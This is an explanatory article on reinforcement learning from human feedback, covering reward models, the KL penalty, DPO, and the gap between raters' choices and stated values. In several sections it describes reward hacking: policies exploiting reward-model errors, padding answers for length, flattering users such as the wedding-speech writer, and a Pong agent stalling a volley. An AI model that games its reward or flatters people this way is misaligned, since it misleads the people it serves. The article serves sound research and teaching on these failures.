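# How training on human feedback rewards what people choose over what they say they value

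## How RLHF turns human choices into a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers mainly use it for chat assistants, after a language model has learned to generate text from a large body of writing. People compare the model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This lets them train for qualities such as clarity or tact, which people recognise easily but nobody knows how to write as a formula.

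The training target is therefore a prediction of what people choose. A person's revealed preference is what their choices imply they want. It can differ from their stated values, which are what they say they want when asked to reflect. A developer's written account of how its assistant should behave also counts as stated values. A person may say they want frank criticism and still pick the answer that flatters them. Training works the same way whether or not people's choices show what they value.

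Some recent papers use the same two terms for the models themselves. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compares the values that 24 language models endorse in the abstract with the options they pick in concrete dilemmas. This tests whether a model is consistent with itself, whereas the question in RLHF is about the people who supply the training signal.

### From comparisons to a score

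A pretrained model has learned to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a huge collection of text. It can continue almost any passage but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to do so by training it to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. But good demonstrations are expensive, and for a quality like tone there is seldom one correct answer to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method for statisticians.

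The next step is to collect comparisons from raters, the people whose judgements supply the training signal, whether they are paid annotators or users of the finished product. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to one prompt, and the rater picks the best or ranks them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step in detail for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 33,000 prompts yielded many times as many comparisons as prompts.

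Developers usually build the reward model out of the fine-tuned language model, replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. To fit it they need a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

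P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, likened the rule to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction. Only the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt are meaningful, and developers fix the overall level by convention.

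Fitting the reward model means finding scores that agree with the choices raters made. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater chooses A and about 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Minimizing the average loss over all comparisons means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

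The gap in reward between two responses measures how consistently raters prefer one of them, and gives no separate information about how much better it is. If every rater notices a small advantage, the gap is large. A serious fault barely lowers a response's reward if most raters overlook it.

The rule also treats all raters as if they shared one scale of quality, though, as Liu and colleagues point out, they differ in expertise, attention and values. It implies that raters stop making mistakes once the gap between two responses' scores is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. The single score also combines many things. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among them, together with the rater's culture and the interface in which the rater made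 the choice.

### From a score to a trained model

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is now a policy: for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The base policy is the same model before RLHF begins, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. Training shifts probability towards responses with high scores, but developers do not let it pursue the score without limit. The reward model has learned only from the kinds of response that raters compared, and its scores become unreliable far from those. Pushing on them too hard leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

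maximise: expected reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ base policy).

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over responses that the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. The weight τ (many papers write β) sets the penalty for each nat, so a small τ permits large changes. Its inverse, 1/τ, measures optimisation pressure, or how strongly training pushes towards high reward.

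This objective has an exact solution. In the ideal policy, the probability of each response is its probability under the base policy, multiplied by exp(r/τ) and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) is the sum that does the rescaling. Because the rule multiplies, a response that the base policy would never produce stays at zero however high its score. Suppose that the base policy writes only the responses A and B from the earlier example, each half the time. The same gap of 1 in reward then has very different effects at different values of τ:

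| τ | Factor by which the odds of A over B grow | How often the ideal policy writes A | KL divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.11 nats |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.33 nats |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.69 nats |

At τ = 1 the policy writes A exactly as often as raters would choose it. At τ = 0.1 it almost always writes A, even though raters would pick B in more than a quarter of comparisons. This is the expected result of maximising a score, which favours the higher-scoring response even when only a modest majority of raters prefer it.

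Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Developers instead approximate the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in early systems. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make the better-scoring responses more likely. PPO limits the size of each update to keep training stable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. The reward model replaces the raters and scores every response the policy tries, even if no person has ever judged one like it.

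### Best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimisation

A reward model can also improve answers without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy draws n responses to the prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing n, like increasing 1/τ in training, favors high-scoring responses more strongly. If the base policy writes A and B equally often and A scores higher, the system returns A 75% of the time with two draws, 94% with four and 99.998% with sixteen. The method is simple and works with almost any model, but it has to generate n answers for every one that the user sees. It also doesn't protect against a bad score. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger n makes it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

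Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes the other way and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the ideal solution above and solved it for the reward. The result is r = τ log(π*/π_base) plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, that term cancels, and with it the sum that nobody can compute. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

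loss = −log σ(τ log[π(chosen)/π_base(chosen)] − τ log[π(rejected)/π_base(rejected)]).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and adjusts the policy most where it currently ranks a pair the wrong way round. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training as DPO's main attractions. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model and the same comparisons, so a flaw in the raters' choices passes into the policy just as it would through a reward model.

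### How the method developed

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari video games rather than text. They were interested in tasks that a person can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which they preferred. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. The experiments also produced an early case of a reward model that captured only part of the goal. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same volley endlessly. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the behaviour changes.

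Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought comparisons and the KL penalty to language models. For simple matters of style, people preferred the new model's text to the original's 86% of the time after training on 5,000 comparisons. But the summarisation models, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences from the article, skipping irrelevant openings, and raters preferred the results even to summaries that people had written. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and some raters seem to have treated copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four summaries about 60% of the time, and with the hired raters only 46% of the time.

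In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close that gap by training raters closely, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring their agreement. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned by imitation alone.

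InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the whole range of requests that customers typed. Raters preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they were asked to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers cared about most. The training therefore did not reward quite what the researchers wanted.

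### Preference rewards beside automatic checks

Human preference is now one of several sources of reward in post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can reward correctness directly, without a rater or reward model. The program typically returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and a prominent example of a model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers also use language models in place of human raters to cut the cost of comparisons, though many systems keep some human supervision.

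Verifiable rewards have narrowed the range of tasks that rely on human preferences, but have not replaced those preferences. Checking the final answer to a sum does not measure whether the explanation is clear or the tone kind. Liu and colleagues therefore regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, and Lambert likewise describes preferences as what developers use when a task has no right answer. Advice, feedback on someone's writing and conversation about personal troubles are all tasks of this kind. How much each kind of reward shapes a particular commercial assistant is harder to establish. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of post-training, and few developers publish theirs.

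### Rater bias and model error

Suppose a man asks an assistant what it thinks of his twenty-minute wedding speech. One answer calls the speech heartfelt and wishes him luck, and another tells him to cut it by half. If raters choose the praise, although on reflection they would want to hear about the length before the wedding, the fault is rater bias, a systematic difference between what raters choose and what is true or what they would endorse on reflection. If raters choose the frank answer but the reward model scores the praise higher, perhaps because winning answers in other comparisons happened to be warmly worded, the fault is model error, a difference between the reward model's scores and what raters would choose.

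Either fault can produce the same assistant, one that praises the speech, but they call for different repairs. More comparisons, or a better reward model, would help to correct model error. They would do nothing for rater bias, and a more accurate reward model would reproduce it more faithfully. Writing r for the reward model's score, h for a score that would match the raters' choices exactly and u for a score based on what is true or what people would endorse, the whole error splits in two:

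r − u = (r − h) + (h − u).

Here r − h is model error and h − u is rater bias. Liu and colleagues combine the two into a single error term, the difference between true utility and learned reward. That is enough to show how optimisation goes wrong, but not which of the two errors needs fixing.

The usual test of a reward model measures only model error. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training group 72.4% of the time, and those of raters outside it 69.6% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model seems to predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater would. A more accurate reward model was still possible. If every comparison split raters in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would imply a split of about 84 to 16, and always predicting the majority's choice would be right 84% of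 the time.

Neither figure measures rater bias, because both use the raters' choices as the standard of success. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a model on the same pool of raters that trained it shows that the model has fitted those people's judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what matters.

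## What a rater's choice does and does not show

The idea that choices reveal wants comes from economics. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, because nobody can observe the satisfaction they get from it. Suppose a shopper can afford either a basket of apples or a basket of pears, and takes the apples. Samuelson would say she has revealed a preference for the apples. To be consistent, she should not take the pears on another day when she could also have afforded the apples. If her choices stay consistent across every chain of such comparisons, an economist can describe her as if she were maximising a single score, and use that score to predict what she will buy next. A reward model produces the same kind of score, except that the Bradley-Terry rule allows for some inconsistency in people's choices.

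A person's choice doesn't always show what would make her better off, as the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s. People sometimes choose what they know will leave them worse off than another option would, because they think they ought to. Sen called this commitment. If a man spends his free Saturday helping a neighbour he dislikes move house, his choice shows much more about his sense of duty than about what he enjoys. Paid raters often make choices like this. If a rater laughs at a cruel joke but marks it down because she was instructed to, her choice reflects the instructions more than her taste.

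Psychologists and behavioural economists have found that choices mix what people want with habit, impulse and error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of this work for machine-learning researchers. People may pick A over B in a direct choice and then rate B higher on a scale. They also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. Many psychologists concluded that people often have no existing preference to reveal and instead form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

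### Two selves and one record of choices

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a guest at a party who notices that he has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who relies on revealed preference, inferring what guests want from what they eat, will refill the bowl, but the guest may want it taken away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right, and the host cannot tell the two cases apart by watching how fast the food disappears.

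Their model puts two selves in one person scrolling through an online feed. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. With probability p the item hooks it, and the person moves on to the next one before the reflective self can object. The reflective self plans ahead and decides whether to open the feed at all. Each item is worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. At every step it has a probability q of still wanting more, and each item costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The expected results of a visit are

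number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas the first term covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the part in which it has had enough but cannot get away. Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the reflective self wants five items on average. Suppose the platform now makes its content more "moreish", which is what Kleinberg and colleagues call a rise in p:

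| p | Expected items per visit | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

A platform that judges by length of visit will settle at ten items, where the visit is worth nothing to the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the value falls to zero in this way whenever only moreishness varies. If the platform improved its content instead, raising q to 0.875 with p at zero, visits would last eight items and be worth 8. A record of eight items per visit could therefore mean a net value of 8, if quality lengthened the visit, or of 2, if moreishness did. When quality and moreishness rise together, engagement and welfare can both improve for a while before they diverge. The platform in the model is designed only to please its users, not to make a profit, and it fails because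 it treats their behaviour as their preference.

A rater comparing two answers faces the same kind of conflict. For example, a student learning to program might ask an assistant for help with an exercise and get two answers, one with the finished solution and one with a hint that would let him work it out. On 70% of comparisons, he decides on impulse and takes the solution. On the other 30%, he stops to think, remembers why he is taking the course, and picks the hint. Strong optimisation pressure turns this modest majority into near-certainty, as it did with responses A and B in the earlier example. If the base policy writes each answer half the time, the ideal policy at τ = 0.1 writes the solution 99.98% of the time, so the choices he made on reflection have almost no influence on the result.

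### Why choices alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that choices alone do not contain enough information to model a rater's impulse and subtract it. They describe a person with a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that behaviour regardless of what the person wants.

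The theorem implies that the student's record fits equally well with someone who wants solutions and wavers a little, someone who wants hints and is weak-willed, or someone who wants nothing in particular and clicks out of habit. Watching him for longer does not help, because the theorem holds even for an observer who can predict every choice he will ever make. An AI system that acts on one of these explanations may therefore serve him badly, and observation cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

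Scientists usually settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help here either. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. Running a planner on a reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no account that fits can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. But some absurd accounts are hardly longer than that description. In one, the person has no wants at all and her planner simply outputs what she does. In another, she wants exactly whatever she does at every moment. A realistic account, with particular goals and particular weaknesses, takes more code. Another account, about as simple as the realistic one, reverses it, so that the person wants the opposite of what she really wants and plans so as to get the least of it. The argument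 depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined exactly, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe this part of their case as semi-formal.

Separating what raters want from the mistakes they make requires an assumption, from outside the data, about what people want or how they err. People make such assumptions all the time, and their frequent agreement about who is acting irrationally suggests that they share many of them. RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry rule, which assumes that raters err only at random. When most raters err in the same direction, that assumption fails, and the reward model learns the error as if it were something they wanted.

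### What raters bring to a comparison

Raters work quickly. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold live conversations with 21 language models and score the replies. The participants scored 68,371 responses, about 45 each, in an average of 70 minutes. That left at most about a minute and a half per response, since the 70 minutes also included a survey, writing prompts and giving detailed feedback. The researchers told the models to keep replies within 50 words. Even so, a rater can notice in that time that an answer is rude, but can seldom find out whether its advice about a mortgage is sound.

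A rater's choice also depends on the instructions. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest response in one half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. For a dangerous request, the two instructions can lead to opposite choices. Raters can also interpret the same instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Checks for careless work will not reveal this difference, because each rater may apply their own interpretation consistently.

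Raters agreed with each other roughly 73% to 77% of the time in the InstructGPT and summarisation projects. Such agreement suggests that they made an effort, but raters will also agree when they all fall for the same confidently stated mistake. Low agreement may come from carelessness, different readings of the task or a real difference in values, and each calls for a different remedy.

Raters sometimes disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person had given to nearly identical material, and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 (36%) were, though these came from only seven pairs of prompts, some of which differed in meaning. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10,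 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version of it at 0.

Forty-four of the inconsistent PRISM cases involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had nothing to form a preference about in 25 of these, and had formed a preference on the spot in 14, as when someone scored a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model at 87 and later at 54. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions do not apply to ratings in general. Both datasets use sliding scales, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a scale adds noise that a simple comparison would avoid. A rater whose scores drift by 20 points might still choose the same response every time.

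The less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so their drift didn't average out as random drift would over enough raters. For 18.6% of prompts, dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. It is still an open question whether a reward model trained on the filtered data would be better.

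A rater's beliefs about the system can also affect her choice. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, so a rater who believes that it does will recommend the short road, even if the car is clumsy and should avoid it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs change people's choices. Participants judged 15 pairs of driving videos, each pairing a faster drive with a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Each group had 46 people after exclusions, and the analysis used only the answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

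Those who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would give the more cautious answers about 31 percentage points more often than the other. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations in which raters misjudged how often an agent made random moves. Raters who believed the agent flawless produced a worse agent than raters who knew its limits when half its moves were random, but a better one when only a tenth were. The study provides no direct evidence about chatbots, but a rater who wrongly assumes that an assistant has looked up its facts may similarly choose a confident answer she would otherwise distrust.

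### Pooling raters with different aims

Developers fit a single score to many raters' comparisons without accounting for who made each choice, what instructions the rater had or what the rater was trying to achieve. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such information hidden context. They found that if every pair of responses is compared equally often and there is enough data, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others.

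Suppose a user asks how to stop taking a medicine, and there are three possible responses. D explains directly, W explains with warnings, and N declines to answer. Sixty per cent of raters care most about directness and rank them D, W, N. The other 40% care most about safety and rank them W, N, D.

| | Share of raters choosing it over D | Over W | Over N | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
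| D (direct) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| W (with warnings) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| N (declines) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters rank D first, so it beats each alternative head to head. W nevertheless has the highest Borda count, so it gets the highest reward. Fitting the reward model to this example gives W a reward about 0.31 higher than D's, so the model predicts that raters will choose W over D 58% of the time. They actually do so 40% of the time. More data would not correct this, because no single set of scores fits all three pairwise comparisons. Some of the model's error therefore comes from using one scale for raters with different aims.

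The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. If N is never among them, D wins by 60 to 40. And raters can exploit the rule. If the first group pretended to rank N above W, the average for W would fall to 40% and D would win.

Voting theorists have long known that Borda's method can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the defects that RLHF inherits. The survey also relays a caution about comparing RLHF to voting. An election has a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an endless variety of responses, and it changes while developers are still collecting comparisons. The theorem describes an ideal case, but a real reward model has to estimate scores for most responses from a limited sample.

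A gap in reward reflects how consistently raters prefer an answer, not how much better it is, so a minority with a lot at stake can lose out. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises American school pupils on applying to college. It could mention Pell Grants, which are federal aid for students from poorer families. If 80% of the users who give feedback are well off, answers that mention the grants will lose most comparisons. If reading about the grants gives a well-off pupil 1 unit of annoyance and a poor pupil 50 units of benefit, mentioning them benefits the average pupil by 9.2 units, but the reward model still learns to score answers higher when they leave the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also show that the usual method does rank responses by average benefit when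 the hidden differences between raters scatter the value of every response in the same way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on real data from HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then had each model score a safe and a harmful response to each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into doing something harmful. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, and the harmlessness model did so for 3.7%. The combined model did so for 25.1%, although half of its data came from raters whose only task was to avoid harm.

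In that dataset, the researchers knew which instructions produced each comparison. Usually the differences come from the raters themselves and can be large. No model in PRISM was the favourite of a majority. In a sample chosen to resemble the US population, the most popular model came first 45% of the time when participants scored it alongside up to three others.

### What people say they want from an assistant

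PRISM was also built to compare stated with revealed preferences. Before the conversations, participants used a slider to show how much they agreed that it was important for an AI model to be factual, fluent, safe, creative and so on. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Answers varied far more on whether a model should reflect the participant's own values, averaging 54 and spanning the whole scale. Each participant then started up to six conversations. In each one, they scored up to four replies to their first message and continued with the highest-scoring model. Afterwards they rated how well that model had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice.

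The qualities people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Those reasons correlated strongly with how well they thought the chosen model had performed, except on safety. Believing that a model was safe correlated much less with giving safety as the reason for choosing it.

This evidence is too weak to prove that people do not choose by their principles. The reasons people gave for their choices are also self-reports, collected afterwards, so the study compares one kind of statement with another. Nearly everyone rated factuality highly in the survey, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. Kirk and colleagues offer further explanations. People may find it hard to say in the abstract what they want, or may give the answer they think researchers hope for. Someone who cares about safety may have asked only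 for things where it was not a concern, such as recipes. And if none of the replies was safe, that person could not have chosen by safety.

Kirk and colleagues took a more direct approach with PRISM, ignoring the reasons raters gave and checking which features of a response went with a high score. Longer replies and those with numbered lists or a closing question tended to score higher. Replies with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" tended to score lower, and outright refusals lower still. The lower scores for such phrases conflict with the wishes of participants who had asked in the survey for a model that is honest about being an AI, but fit the wishes of those who had asked for one that sounds human. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

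*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson, 2025) presents a method that automatically extracts the features that predict raters' choices in a preference dataset and describes them in plain language. Developers can then compare what the data rewards with what they intended to reward. But a feature that predicts choices is not necessarily what raters were responding to. For example, answers with numbered lists may win because raters like lists, or because more thorough answers tend to contain them.

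### When the statement is the weaker evidence

There are good reasons to judge raters' stated values by their choices, rather than the other way around as we have so far. Saying you love frank criticism is easy and makes a good impression. Survey researchers call this social desirability and treat it as a routine source of error. Choosing, by contrast, has consequences, though small ones. Participants in PRISM had to keep talking to the model they had scored highest.

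People also state opinions they do not hold. In a 1964 study, the American political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers people gave to the same political questions at different times, and on several issues the answers were close to random. Later researchers found that adding a "don't know" option substantially changes survey results. Someone asked for the first time how important creativity is in a language model may well give a number without having a view.

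A considered statement can also be wrong about the case at hand. The student who believes in hints may have an exercise due in an hour and four others still to do, so taking the solution may be sensible. Calling his choice an impulse favors his general resolution over his knowledge of the situation. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly adopt the perspective of the reflective self. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) questions whether anyone can settle the matter in general, because people have preferences at several levels and over several spans of time, and it is unclear which should have authority. Preferences also change as people use the system, so what people say today may predict next year's wishes no better than what they choose today.

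Some of the same tests apply to stated values and to choices. A real preference tends to persist over time, survive a change of wording, fit with the person's related attitudes and predict what she does elsewhere. If a stated wish passes these tests and the contrary choice depends on the order in which the answers appeared, there is a case for trusting the statement. The reverse can happen just as easily. But a craving can also pass all of these tests. A guest who has reached for the crisps for ten years has a very stable disposition, yet may have regretted it every time.

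Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the terms of the dispute. They describe a common view that an AI system serves one person by satisfying her preferences as fully as possible, and many people by satisfying some aggregate of theirs. Developers apply the first idea when they fit a reward model to one rater's choices, and the second when they pool the choices of many raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that preferences are basic in this way, whether for describing people, finding out what they value or judging how a system ought to behave. If they are right, a rater's choice and her answer to a survey are both only evidence of what she has reason to want, and a developer who used survey answers instead of choices would still need a way to judge how good that evidence is.

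## What reward models learn besides quality

To predict raters' choices, a reward model can use any feature that separates winning answers from losing ones. If winning answers tend to be longer, the model will learn to score longer answers higher, whether or not raters care about length. Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the choice without being the reason for it.

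Suppose raters care only about completeness and choose the more complete of two answers 80% of the time. If the longer answer is also the more complete one in 75% of pairs, the longer answer wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of comparisons, even though raters ignore length.

A reward model that could judge completeness perfectly would gain nothing from length. Judging it takes some understanding of the question, though, while length is easy to detect. Suppose the reward model can tell which answer is more complete only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. Length then adds information, and the scores with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss give credit for both:

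| What the score depends on | Extra reward for seeming more complete | Extra reward for being longer | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| True completeness | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |
| Length alone | – | 0.62 | 65% |
| Estimated completeness alone | 0.75 | 0 | 68% |
| Estimated completeness and length | 0.65 | 0.47 | 68% |

If someone pads an answer with sentences that add nothing, these raters would choose the padded version half the time. But its reward is 0.47 higher, so the reward model predicts that they will choose it 62% of the time. If the base policy writes the padded and plain versions equally often, the ideal policy at τ = 0.1 writes the padded one 99% of the time.

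If the reward model scores padded answers higher, that is model error, because the raters are indifferent to padding. It would be rater bias if the raters chose padded answers because they mistook length for thoroughness.

### Length

RLHF tends to make answers longer. Researchers had noticed this by 2020 but mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the PPO algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and dialogues in which a language model had been prompted to write better and worse replies (RLCD). Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

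The researchers grouped answers from before and after training by length, in bands 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards within each band. Improvements unrelated to length should show up as higher rewards for answers of similar length. These gains made up only 2% of the total increase in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. The policies trained with this formula beat the pre-RLHF model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while policies trained with ordinary RLHF beat it in 58%, 58% and 63%.

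The judges in these comparisons were language models standing in for human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may favour long answers too. But length cannot fully explain the judges' choices, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though these answers were longer than the length-only policy's. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy learned to write more descriptively as it wrote more.

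The human choices in WebGPT favoured length only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched them 55.7% of the time. But among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers followed individual comparisons through training and found that the model's predictions stayed close to 50/50 on most of them. Where it was confidently wrong, people had usually chosen the shorter answer. Training thus turned a slight preference for length in the data into a strong one, which is model error. The slight preference in the data could reflect careless rating or a reasonable liking for thorough answers, and the comparisons do not show which.

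Policies trained with newer reward models still write longer answers. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied two standard training algorithms to two models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, as baselines for their own method. Answers grew by 15% to 43%. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with a fixed set of reference answers, win rates rose by 7.6 to 10.2 percentage points. After a statistical correction for length, they rose by 5.5 to 7.2 points, so 63% to 73% of the improvement remained. These figures can't be compared directly with the within-band gains from 2023, which measured reward rather than wins, but they suggest that length explains only part of the improvement from current training.

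### A confident tone

Raters themselves mistake confident wording for quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers for overall quality and another to mark specific errors. Needless refusals lowered the quality scores most, while factual errors and misreporting of what the user had supplied lowered them much less.

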